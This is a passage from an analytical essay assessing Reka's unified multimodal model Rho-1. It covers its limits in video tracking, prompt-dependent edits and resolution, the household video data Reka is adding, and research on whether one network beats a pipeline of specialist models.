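Both remedies have drawbacks. At Rho-1's resolution, one token for every 32 by 32 pixels gives 21 × 12, or 252, tokens per frame, so 120 separate frames take about 30,000 tokens. Compressing every four frames together, as NVIDIA does for the latents in Cosmos 3, reduces that to about 7,600. In Reka's test, the positions came from the simulator, but for real video they would have to come from a tracking program, the kind of separate, specialized tool that Rho-1 is meant to replace.

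*Downscaling Intelligence* offers some direct evidence that size helps. It found that shrinking the language model inside a multimodal system hurt performance most on visually demanding tasks, including grounding. A larger Rho-1 should therefore ground words better, at least in single pictures. The study's remedy for small models, which loosely resembles Reka's use of text, is to train them to write out the relevant visual details and then reason about them step by step.

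A larger model may not fix Rho-1's problems with video. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from companies with far larger training budgets than Reka's, and they still do badly on clean, simulated scenes. Extra parameters also can't recover frames that the network never received. Reka's earlier model Flash 3 is further evidence against size as the main cause. In March 2025 Reka was promoting "long-horizon tracking" as a strength of Flash 3, which is only slightly larger than Rho-1 but didn't have to generate pictures. Rho-1 may be worse at following objects because its training included less data of that kind, or because generation used much of the computing budget. Reka could test this by training the understanding stream on more tracking examples without changing the model's size.

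### Edits that depend on the prompt

The snowstorm edit in the lighthouse session worked, but the same model might fail if asked to paint the lighthouse door blue. It might ignore the request, paint the whole tower blue, or paint the door and also move the house. Reka's prompt in the demonstration asks for "white snow" and "natural colors". Such careful wording suggests that earlier attempts went wrong, although this is a guess.

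One likely reason for such unevenness is that small edits have little effect on the training loss. Each frame has 252 tokens, and a door might occupy one or two of them. A model that ignores an instruction to change the door and copies the original clip still gets more than 99% of the picture right, so its loss rises very little. A snowstorm changes nearly every patch, so copying the clip produces a large loss, and training strongly favors following the instruction. But a model that has learned to change everything may also alter the house, which should stay the same. Developers can partly correct for the weak training signal from small edits by giving changed patches more weight in the loss.

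The other likely reason is a shortage of examples. To learn an edit, a model needs two versions of the same clip that differ only in what the instruction mentions. The web has plenty of footage of snow and of clear days, but almost no pairs with the same camera path, so developers use other models to make them. Building Ditto-1M, a 2025 collection of one million synthetic video edits, took more than 12,000 GPU-days, or 288,000 GPU-hours. That is about 40% of the chip time in Rho-1's whole training run, although the chips may have been different. Edits that the generating models often get wrong will also be rare or faulty in the resulting data.

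Tests of editing need at least two scores, one for following the instruction and one for preserving everything else. A common method is to multiply the two and take the square root. A model that returns the clip unchanged gets 10 out of 10 for preservation but 0 for following the instruction, so its combined score is 0. Scores of 9 and 4 give a combined score of 6. But an average over many prompts can hide the problem Reka admits. A success rate of 70% might mean that every type of edit works most of the time, or that all weather changes work and all removals fail. Separate results for each type of edit, with several wordings of each request, would distinguish between these cases.

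Judging thousands of clips by hand is slow, so developers often use a model that reads video instead. This is risky for the reasons above. For example, a model that skips frames can miss a house that disappears for a tenth of a second.

The evidence for Reka's claim about editing is fairly good. Deng and colleagues tracked how many training tokens BAGEL needed to reach 85% of its best score on different skills. It needed about 0.18 trillion for understanding pictures and 0.68 trillion for generating them, the skills that editing builds on, but 2.64 trillion for ordinary edits and 3.61 trillion for edits that require reasoning. If Rho-1 is still partway through the same progression, more training should make its edits more dependable.

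However, if half of Rho-1's parameters process each token, its 10²⁴ operations are enough for about 17 trillion tokens, far more than BAGEL had seen when its edits became good. Many of Rho-1's tokens must have gone to language, which BAGEL had already learned, and editing video is harder than editing the single pictures BAGEL works on. The comparison suggests that the number of suitable examples matters more than the total number of tokens, but it doesn't show that Rho-1 has had enough training.

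Reasoning before an edit can help too. BAGEL's score on a set of difficult edits rose from 44.9 to 55.3 out of 100 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Rho-1 already does this, so Reka can't improve it by adding that step.

### The cap on resolution

Rho-1's frames are 672 by 384 pixels, or about 258,000 pixels in total, fewer than a standard DVD's. Fine detail, such as lettering, suffers first. A sign that is 100 pixels wide in a 720p frame would be only about 52 pixels wide in Rho-1's, so ten letters would get about five pixels each, barely enough to be legible.

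The pixel count is easy to measure, but it only sets an upper limit on detail. A blurry video at 1,280 by 720 pixels can contain less detail than a sharp one at half the size. Developers can check how much detail the model produces by asking it to generate signs with specified text and counting the correct letters.

Raising the resolution from 672 by 384 to 1,280 by 720 gives about 3.6 times as many pixels and, if each token still covers the same area, 3.6 times as many tokens. The computation needed to pass the tokens through the network's weights grows by the same factor. The computation for attention grows faster, because 3.6 times as many queries and keys make about 13 times as many pairs.

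The total cost depends on how much of the work is attention. Suppose it is a fifth at the current resolution:

cost at 720p = 0.8 × 3.57 + 0.2 × 12.8 ≈ 5.4 times the current cost

This would leave Rho-1 only slightly faster than real time. By the earlier estimate, denoising takes about half of the one second that the distilled model needs for a 5.3-second clip. With 5.4 times the computation, denoising would take 2.7 seconds. If the other half-second is mostly decoding, it would grow with the number of pixels to 1.8 seconds, for a total of about 4.5 seconds. The speed that Reka advertises may therefore depend on the cap.

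A larger model would make this worse, because each token would pass through more weights. The only kind of scale that could help is a larger training budget. Developers commonly train at low resolution for most of a run and finish with a shorter stage at high resolution, since by then the network has already learned what things look like and how they move. If Reka repeated a tenth of its video training at 720p, the extra stage would take about 54% as much compute as all the video training so far. That is feasible, but every clip users generated afterwards would still take more compute.

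Reka can generate larger video than Rho-1 does, since its earlier 30-billion-parameter model streams at 720p. PixVerse, a Chinese video company, says its R1 model responds in real time at up to 1080p (zhangxinyue, 2026, *PixVerse Releases World's First Real-Time World Model for Interactive Video*). Higher resolution is harder for Rho-1 because the same network also has to hold a conversation, with every earlier clip in its memory. At NVIDIA's compression rate and 24 frames per second, four 5.3-second clips take about 32,000 tokens at the current resolution and would take about 115,000 at 720p.

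Stronger compression would avoid some of the extra computation. If each token covered eight frames instead of four, a 720p clip would need 1.8 times as many tokens as Rho-1 uses now, and about 3.2 times as many attention pairs. But the decoder would have to reconstruct more frames from each token, so fast movement would probably be reproduced less accurately. Alternatively, a separate network could enlarge the finished video. This takes little compute and often looks good, but the added detail is invented. Letters on an enlarged sign may be crisp without forming words, and a robot shouldn't rely on the sharpened edge of a cup.

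### The data Reka is adding

Reka attributes the limits to data as well as scale. In an interview about its data work, Reka argues that data matters as much as architecture for a world model. Reka's *World Model Data Pipeline* describes a team preparing petabytes of video and images for an omni model trained from scratch. The video runs to hundreds of thousands of hours, according to Reka's *How do we prepare data for a World Language Action model?* Reka trained Flash 3 on millions of hours. If the smaller figure describes Rho-1's training set, Rho-1 was trained on less video than Flash 3, even though Rho-1 has to generate video and Flash 3 only had to describe it.

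RekaDaily-10k is the clearest public example of the kind of data Reka wants more of. Reka (2026) paid people to record their own housework, such as folding laundry, washing dishes, unpacking groceries and changing a bulb, with phones mounted on their heads. In the unscripted footage, hands leave the picture, people abandon a job and return to it, and someone may walk in and interrupt. Reka released 10,865 hours of raw footage and a 10,200-hour processed version, cut into about 6.4 million captioned clips. Anyone can use both, including commercially. About 3,000 hours of the raw footage come with motion-sensor readings, which could help a model distinguish the wearer's head movements from the movement of objects.

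Footage of hands moving things is valuable for a model that must predict what happens when a robot grips a cup. Web video has less of this footage than one might expect, because people edit out the dull parts. *WoW* (2025), which introduces a world model for robots, argues that large-scale, real-world interaction is a cornerstone of physical intuition. However, *WoW* concerns robots that act, and watching someone else's hands is a weaker form of interaction.

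At Rho-1's resolution and NVIDIA's rate of compression, the 10,200 hours of footage in RekaDaily-10k come to about 56 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the 17 trillion that Reka's computing budget could have covered. Claru, the business that collects Reka's footage, describes a larger set from another company on its page *Egocentric-100K*. That set has 100,405 hours of factory and manual work and is also free for commercial use. RekaDaily-10k is more useful for its variety of real homes than for its length.

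Its effect would also differ from one limit to another. For drift, the full recordings matter most, because they show what a kitchen looks like after 20 minutes of continuous use. The processed clips average only 5.8 seconds, so a model trained on those alone would have almost no examples of how a long scene stays consistent. It would also still need training in correcting its own errors.

The video data lacks labels for grounding. Reka's list of what it supplies with each processed clip includes a caption, activity labels and sample questions and answers, but no boxes around objects. Software writes the captions, and Reka acknowledges that even the best models it could use for this still struggle to follow changes over long periods. If the captioning model loses track of an object such as a mug, adding a million hours of video with its captions would mostly teach Rho-1 to make the same mistake.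 Reka also has human annotators who can correct such errors, but their workload grows with the amount of footage.

About 1,670 hours of the footage are in 4K, and Reka would have to shrink them to fit Rho-1's pixel cap, so a lack of high-resolution video is not the obstacle to raising it. Training for edits requires pairs of scenes that differ in only one detail, such as the colour of a plate, which a simulator can produce and household recordings can't. Reka already rendered 600 scenes in two versions for PhysicalRealismBench-U, with one difference between the versions and the exact position of every object recorded. The same method could produce edit pairs and tracking labels in large numbers. Reka notes that synthetic scenes leave out much of the clutter of real homes, so a model would need both kinds of video.

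## Is one network better than a chain of specialists?

Training Rho-1 on more data and at a larger scale makes sense only if enlarging one network is better than the usual alternative of improving each specialist in a pipeline separately. In *Rho-1*, Reka argues against pipelines because each handoff adds delay, each specialist receives only a narrow request, and the divisions between models prevent end-to-end training. Reka's case also depends on its claim that training in one modality improves a model's skills in the others.

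Reka concludes from this that unification is "the core prerequisite for physical AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Physical AGI would extend this to physical tasks, so that a robot could, for example, find the ingredients and cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen. There is no agreed test for it. Reka uses a similarly broad phrase in the press release on its merger with Moonvalley, where it describes itself as building "foundational intelligence for the physical world".

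### How much time handoffs take

In a pipeline, the central model would start the snowstorm edit from the lighthouse session by writing a request and sending it with the clip to a video editor. The editor would encode the clip, denoise a new one, decode it and send it back. The central model would then have to encode the new clip before it could answer questions about it. Handoffs would account for only part of the total time, mainly through moving the data, queueing for the editor and encoding the same clip more than once. Writing the request doesn't count as handoff time, because Rho-1 also writes a shot plan before it generates anything.

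Suppose the handoffs take 0.3 seconds. If the editor is as slow as Rho-1's base model probably is, a 5.3-second clip takes about 6.7 seconds to generate, and the handoffs are 4% of the total wait. With an editor as fast as the distilled Rho-1, the same clip takes one second and the handoffs are 23%. Reka's objection therefore gets stronger as generation gets faster, and is strongest for robots. Robbyant's LingBot-VA 2.0 plans a stretch of movement in 142 milliseconds, so an extra 0.3 seconds would triple the time between plans.

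The 0.3-second figure is an assumption. Two models on the same server can exchange a request in milliseconds, while a busy service run by another company might take seconds to respond. A developer who controls all the specialists can keep them loaded on neighbouring chips and remove much of the delay. One network doesn't necessarily avoid the repeated encoding either, since BAGEL has to encode each picture it finishes.

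Separate models can also work at the same time. LingBot-VA 2.0's planner runs alongside its action model, so the robot can keep moving even when planning is slow. A single network avoids the handoff between models, but it could make the robot slower if it has to finish a paragraph of reasoning before it outputs a movement.

### Whether a fuller request would be enough

A written request leaves things out, and it isn't always clear beforehand which details will matter. A user might mention that a film is set in 1920, then much later ask for a boat in the harbour. If the central model passes on only "add a fishing boat", the specialist may draw one with an outboard motor and a radar mast.

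The obvious remedy is to send the specialist the whole conversation, including its pictures. This takes some extra computation, but many image models already accept long prompts and several images. Reka could reply that a specialist must learn to use a long conversation, and that a generator that follows one well already does part of what an omni model does. That is a fair point, but the developer could still train and replace the generator separately.

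Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this remedy in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*. They used picture edits in which the user describes a goal and the system has to work out what to change. They trained three models from the same starting weights on the same examples. One did the whole job, a planner looked at the picture and wrote an explicit instruction, and an executor made the edit. The executor received the planner's instruction, the original picture and the user's own words, so the main thing it lacked was the planner's reasoning.

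The single model still did better. It scored 18.9% on the RISEBench benchmark, compared with 16.7% for the pair, and 68.3 out of 100 on KRIS-Bench, compared with 66.5. The RISEBench scores correspond to 68 and 60 successes in 360 edits, a difference that would often arise by chance between two equally good systems, and the pair did better on the logical puzzles. The KRIS-Bench result is somewhat more convincing because the single model led in all three categories, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

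A developer could also have prepared the pair better by training the executor on the planner's real output. The executor learned from the correct instructions in the training data, but in the test it had to follow whatever the planner wrote, including mistakes. The experiment gives Reka some support, even against a specialist with a generous request, but the measured advantage is small and could shrink against a better pipeline.

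### What end-to-end training can correct

During training, the software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. In a single network, it can trace an error in a picture back through the generation stream and the shared attention to weights that processed the user's words. In a pipeline, it can't trace the error past the point where one model passes text to another, because no tiny change turns "boat" into "ship". Training therefore can't directly use the generator's error to adjust the planner that produced the word.

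However, Rho-1 has a similar gap, because it also writes its shot plan in words. In the lighthouse session, it turned a request for a low aerial view into a "low-angle" one. With the standard losses, an error in the picture can change how the network interprets the plan, but it doesn't teach the network to choose different words. Reinforcement learning can do that, by scoring finished pictures and making the choices that led to good ones more likely. But developers can also use it on a pipeline, by rewarding the planner for the specialist's results.

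A single network adds a second route for information, one that doesn't pass through words. The generation stream can attend to the conversation directly, so a poor plan need not ruin the picture. Access to the clips themselves may also have helped Rho-1 recover from its mix-up about the snow. If four models in a chain each succeed 95% of the time and none can check earlier material, the chain succeeds only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the time.

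There is also some evidence that separate outputs weaken a model. *MODUS* (2026) compares two versions of BAGEL trained on the same data from the same starting weights. One puts many kinds of visual information into one sequence, and the other has a small separate output head for each of several kinds. The version with separate heads did worse, especially at estimating which way each visible surface faces. Rho-1 seems to follow the more successful approach, at least for boxes.

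### Whether generating and understanding help each other

Reka's claim about learning has the most research behind it, and the results differ by direction. *Context Unrolling in Omni Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an encouraging case. Its model, Omni, was trained on text, images, video and three-dimensional geometry, and can use these abilities as intermediate steps. On about 200 questions about space, such as where one object lies relative to another across two photographs, Omni got 27.1% right when it answered directly and 28.2% when it reasoned in writing first. When it first generated views of the scene from new angles, it got 34.2% right, or about 14 more correct answers than when it answered directly.

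This shows that a model can make good use of pictures it generates, but not that learning to generate them improved its understanding. Omni was compared only with itself, and a language model that called a separate view generator might gain just as much. Testing the claim about learning requires comparing a model that learned both skills with one that learned only one.

In *UniG2U-Bench*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared about 21 existing unified models with the understanding-only models they came from or closely resembled. They assembled 3,000 questions on subjects such as geometry, mazes and optical illusions. Most of the unified models did worse. OmniGen2, for example, scored 32.0% when it answered directly, while its base model scored 34.5%. However, the unified models often did better on spatial questions and some illusions, even when their overall scores were lower.

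Wen and colleagues blame interference between the two kinds of training. They reject the idea that the models forgot what they knew, because the models' developers kept training them on understanding tasks. That isn't a strong argument, since the later training data may have been worse than the data used to train the base models. BAGEL gained 2.5 points, but it was built from a text-only language model, so Wen and colleagues had to compare it with a similar vision-language model instead of the model it started from.

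Drawing before answering usually lowered the scores further, with some large exceptions. BAGEL solved 2% of the maze questions directly and 28% when it drew the intermediate positions. But Ovis-U1 fell from 33% to under 1% on sliding puzzles when it did the same. Using a pipeline also lowered the score, from 39.0% for GPT-4o alone to 35.4% with a separate image generator. A wrong drawing misleads the model that uses it, even if a different network drew it.

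Controlled training runs can separate the causes better. For *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford trained models with 2.3 billion parameters on a fixed 50 billion tokens for one skill, then added up to 200 billion tokens for another. More language data improved both image understanding and image generation. More understanding data also improved generation, but more generation data neither helped nor hurt understanding or language much.

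The design slightly favours the first two findings, because the models with added data also trained for longer. A developer with a fixed budget would still need to know whether those 200 billion tokens would have helped a picture generator more if they had been pictures. Even with the extra training, generation didn't help understanding, and that benefit is the harder one for Reka to establish.

A second experiment used simple computer-drawn scenes that let the researchers remove one concept from one kind of training. Some models learned to draw yellow objects but weren't trained to answer questions about them. These models couldn't answer such questions reliably, but they learned to do so faster than models with no training on yellow. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites a related finding called modal aphasia, in which a model reproduces an image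 accurately but can't reliably describe it in words. Shared weights don't guarantee that a fact learned in one modality is available in another.

The results also depend on the architecture. Wu and colleagues started from a 1.7-billion-parameter language model and compared joint training with separate training under different ways of sharing weights.

| How the model shares its weights | Understanding: trained alone → jointly | Generation: trained alone → jointly |
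|---|---|---|
| One set for everything | 60.7 → 61.8 | 51.2 → 51.0 |
| A separate set for all image tokens | 59.5 → 57.5 | 57.6 → 63.5 |
| A separate set only for images being generated | Jointly: 62.4 | Jointly: 64.0 |

The understanding scores come from vision-centred tests, and the generation scores from a test of whether pictures match their prompts. With fully shared weights, joint training also made the pictures noticeably less attractive, according to a model that predicts human preferences. The last design, which resembles Rho-1's two streams, had the table's best scores for both skills. It received extra training in reconstructing masked pictures, so the architecture may not explain all of its lead, but the result is good evidence that learning both skills doesn't have to make a model worse at either.

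Wu and colleagues also tested whether learning to draw helps a model more than learning to describe the same drawings. Adding drawing exercises to the training of a model that solves geometry problems raised its score on one test from 59.9 to 65.4. Description exercises based on the same drawings raised it to 63.6, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the extra material and the rest from learning to draw. Drawing also did better on two broader mathematics tests, but description helped slightly more on another geometry test.

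In *OmniTaskonomy*, Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the BAGEL model on one of 19 image-generation tasks, such as drawing a depth map, then on ordinary questions about pictures, and tested it on 9,444 questions. Of the 19 skills with enough questions to compare, five improved significantly with at least one generation task. Training on depth maps improved judgments of distance by up to 3.8 percentage points, and training on filling in missing parts of pictures improved judgments of order by 7.2. None of the tasks improved text reading.

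With 361 combinations, chance alone would produce about 18 apparently significant results. But at least 35 of the significant results were gains in just three skills (counting, distance and order), which chance is unlikely to explain. However, the baseline had no extra training to match the generation stage, so some of the improvement may come from training on more pictures.

These gains can require a lot of training data. In one of Ge and colleagues' exercises, the model received shuffled views of a picture at different zoom levels and either drew them in order or wrote the order as text. Training on 100,000 drawing examples and 1,000 written answers worked about as well as training on 10,000 written answers alone, so about 11 drawing examples replaced each written answer. That could still be worthwhile for Reka, because ordinary video provides examples for generation without anyone writing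 answers.

The order of training also mattered, as the improvement grew steadily when generation came first but not when the two kinds of example were mixed from the start. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* instead favours joint training from the beginning. Both results could be right because the settings differ. Ge and colleagues were adding narrow skills to a finished model, whereas Reka trained Rho-1 from scratch, so the Meta and Oxford result is more relevant to Rho-1.

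*UnifiedVisual* (2025) reports that learning to understand images and learning to generate them each improve the other. When a model was trained on a fixed set of 120,000 understanding examples, adding up to 120,000 generation examples steadily improved its answers about which objects a picture contains. The examples came from a dataset designed to make the two skills support each other, and ordinary web data may not have the same effect.

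For robots, the closest evidence comes from *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*. Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 robot policies at the Toyota Research Institute on different mixtures of data, then tested them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. Adding pictures with text made the policies better at handling unfamiliar tasks, changed surroundings and new instructions, but not at familiar tasks. Adding the robot's own movements as discrete tokens brought no significant benefit, so putting actions into the same format as words isn't enough by itself. None of the policies learned to generate pictures, so the study doesn't show whether Rho-1's video training improves its control of a robot arm.

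These studies support Reka's approach most strongly where understanding helps generation. Generation also seems to help understanding, but mostly with spatial reasoning, geometry and counting. Robots need those skills, so Reka may benefit more from this than a chatbot company would.

### The case for specialists

A pipeline's owner can replace one part without changing the others, and Yang and colleagues' own experiments show how valuable that can be. On a test of complicated picture prompts, Omni scored 43.9 when it wrote a detailed description before drawing, and 52.2 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the description. Using a model that wrote better descriptions helped more than keeping the work in one network. But the score rose to 57.2 when Omni also made its own rough visual plan, so the plan added useful information that Gemini's description lacked.

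It is also easier to scale one part of a pipeline. A pipeline could send video requests to Reka's 30-billion-parameter model, which has a higher resolution than Rho-1, and use a small, fast model for conversation. To enlarge Rho-1's generation stream, Reka would have to do more training on a network that also handles conversation and robot control, and then check that none of its other skills had got worse.

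Specialists are also easier to test, for the same reason. Engineers can give a separate object detector thousands of pictures and measure how often its boxes are right, and the result stays valid until they change the detector. They can also read what one model sends to the next. In Rho-1, the generation stream can use everything in the state, so a sensible shot plan doesn't prove that the plan produced the picture. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (2026) warns that unified models can be harder to interpret and control, and can have difficulty combining familiar elements in new ways.

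Joint training can also make skills compete for the network's limited capacity. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, the researchers trained models on equal amounts of text and images and measured perplexity, a score for errors in predicting text, where lower is better. Learning to generate plain coloured backgrounds alongside text lowered perplexity by 0.21 compared with training on text alone. Real photographs raised it by 0.08 and video by 0.05. These increases are small, and larger models may have more room for both skills, but Rho-1 has to generate real video.

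Developers can also combine the two approaches. *UNITE* (2026) merges separately trained specialists for navigation, driving and other tasks into one model, with a router that selects an expert for each job. The specialists differ greatly in ability. On one navigation test, the navigation specialist succeeded 57.5% of the time and the driving specialist 0.1%. Before compression, the combined model beat all its specialists on two tests of understanding three-dimensional scenes. Black Forest Labs instead started with a general model and turned it into a specialist for robots, FLUX 3 Action.

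### Vesta: one planner, separate controllers

NVIDIA makes a similar argument to Reka's for part of a robot's software. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Vesta, locates objects, plans routes, reasons about scenes and decides what a robot should do next. NVIDIA argues that using a separate model for each job costs more to run, and that an error in one model can cause failures in the others. To test using one model instead, it fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on examples of all four jobs.

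NVIDIA reports that Vesta beats the best earlier model in each category by more than 10 points on average. Nearly all of that lead comes from planning actions, where Vesta scored 75.4, 36.9 points above the next best model. It led by 3.9 points in reasoning about scenes, 0.5 in locating objects and 0.1 in navigation, where the competitor was a dedicated navigation model. Matching a specialist at navigation is impressive, but the large planning lead was over other general models that may never have had comparable training.

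The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of merging. To do that, NVIDIA would have to train four copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, each on one part of Vesta's data, and compare them with Vesta on the same tests. If the copies did well, that would suggest Vesta's success came from its data rather than from merging.

Vesta uses a hierarchy for movement. It writes the next task in words, and a separate policy, GR00T N1.6, moves the robot's arms. In navigation, it chooses points to walk to, and another controller moves the legs. On real tasks that required counting or remembering, adding Vesta improved average success by 38.3% over GR00T N1.6 alone, which has no memory of what it has already done. Replacing Vesta with the original Qwen3-VL as the planner removed much of that benefit.

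This division suits the different speeds of the two jobs. Deciding which fruit comes next can take a second, but keeping hold of a slippery one requires corrections many times a second. Reka could reply that words are a poor way to tell a hand how to grip, and that Rho-1's design could let the movement depend on everything the model sees. That might matter more for a cracked egg than for a lemon. Vesta's results don't show which design is better, because NVIDIA didn't compare Vesta with a version that controlled the arms itself.

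### From an advantage to a prerequisite

Even if one network were faster and more accurate than a chain of specialists, that wouldn't show that physical AGI requires one. The best argument for Reka's stronger claim, that it does, is that designers have to decide in advance what information separate models pass to each other. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen will meet situations the designers didn't foresee, and eventually it will need a detail that the models don't pass on.

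Separate models can exchange more than short text messages. One model can pass its internal activations to another, or let the other attend to its KV cache. Rho-1's two streams already have separate weights and meet only in attention, so the distinction between one network and two closely connected ones isn't sharp. Separation also isn't always a handicap, since VERA, the MIT system with a separate planner and controller, pressed a hidden button where a jointly trained model failed. Reka has a reasonable case for high-bandwidth connections between skills, but a much weaker one for requiring every skill to share a single set of weights.

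### A fair comparison

A proper test would train one network and a pipeline of specialists with the same data and compute, then give both the same tasks. At Rho-1's size, each side would get about 10²⁴ training operations. The pipeline team could divide these among a vision-language model, a video generator and a robot policy. It should be able to try several splits in smaller runs first, since a bad split would understate what a pipeline can do. Each specialist should receive the full conversation.

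The jobs should include single edits, long sessions in which a late request depends on an early detail, and robot tasks where a tool slips or an object moves. Researchers would record each system's success, delay and memory use. To detect a gap as small as the one Wu and colleagues found on RISEBench, they would need roughly 5,000 edits per system, far more than that benchmark offers, although comparing the systems' results edit by edit would reduce that number.

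Wu and colleagues' experiment is the nearest published equivalent. It matches the starting weights and the task data, but covers only still pictures and uses a small model. No such comparison for Rho-1 seems to be public, and building a matched chain of specialists for language, video and robot control would be expensive. Reka could begin with a cheaper test by connecting its language model Flash 3 to its 30-billion-parameter video model, then running the lighthouse session on that pair and on Rho-1. The training budgets wouldn't match, but judges who didn't know which system made each clip could at least tell whether Rho-1 gives users a better result than the parts Reka already had.
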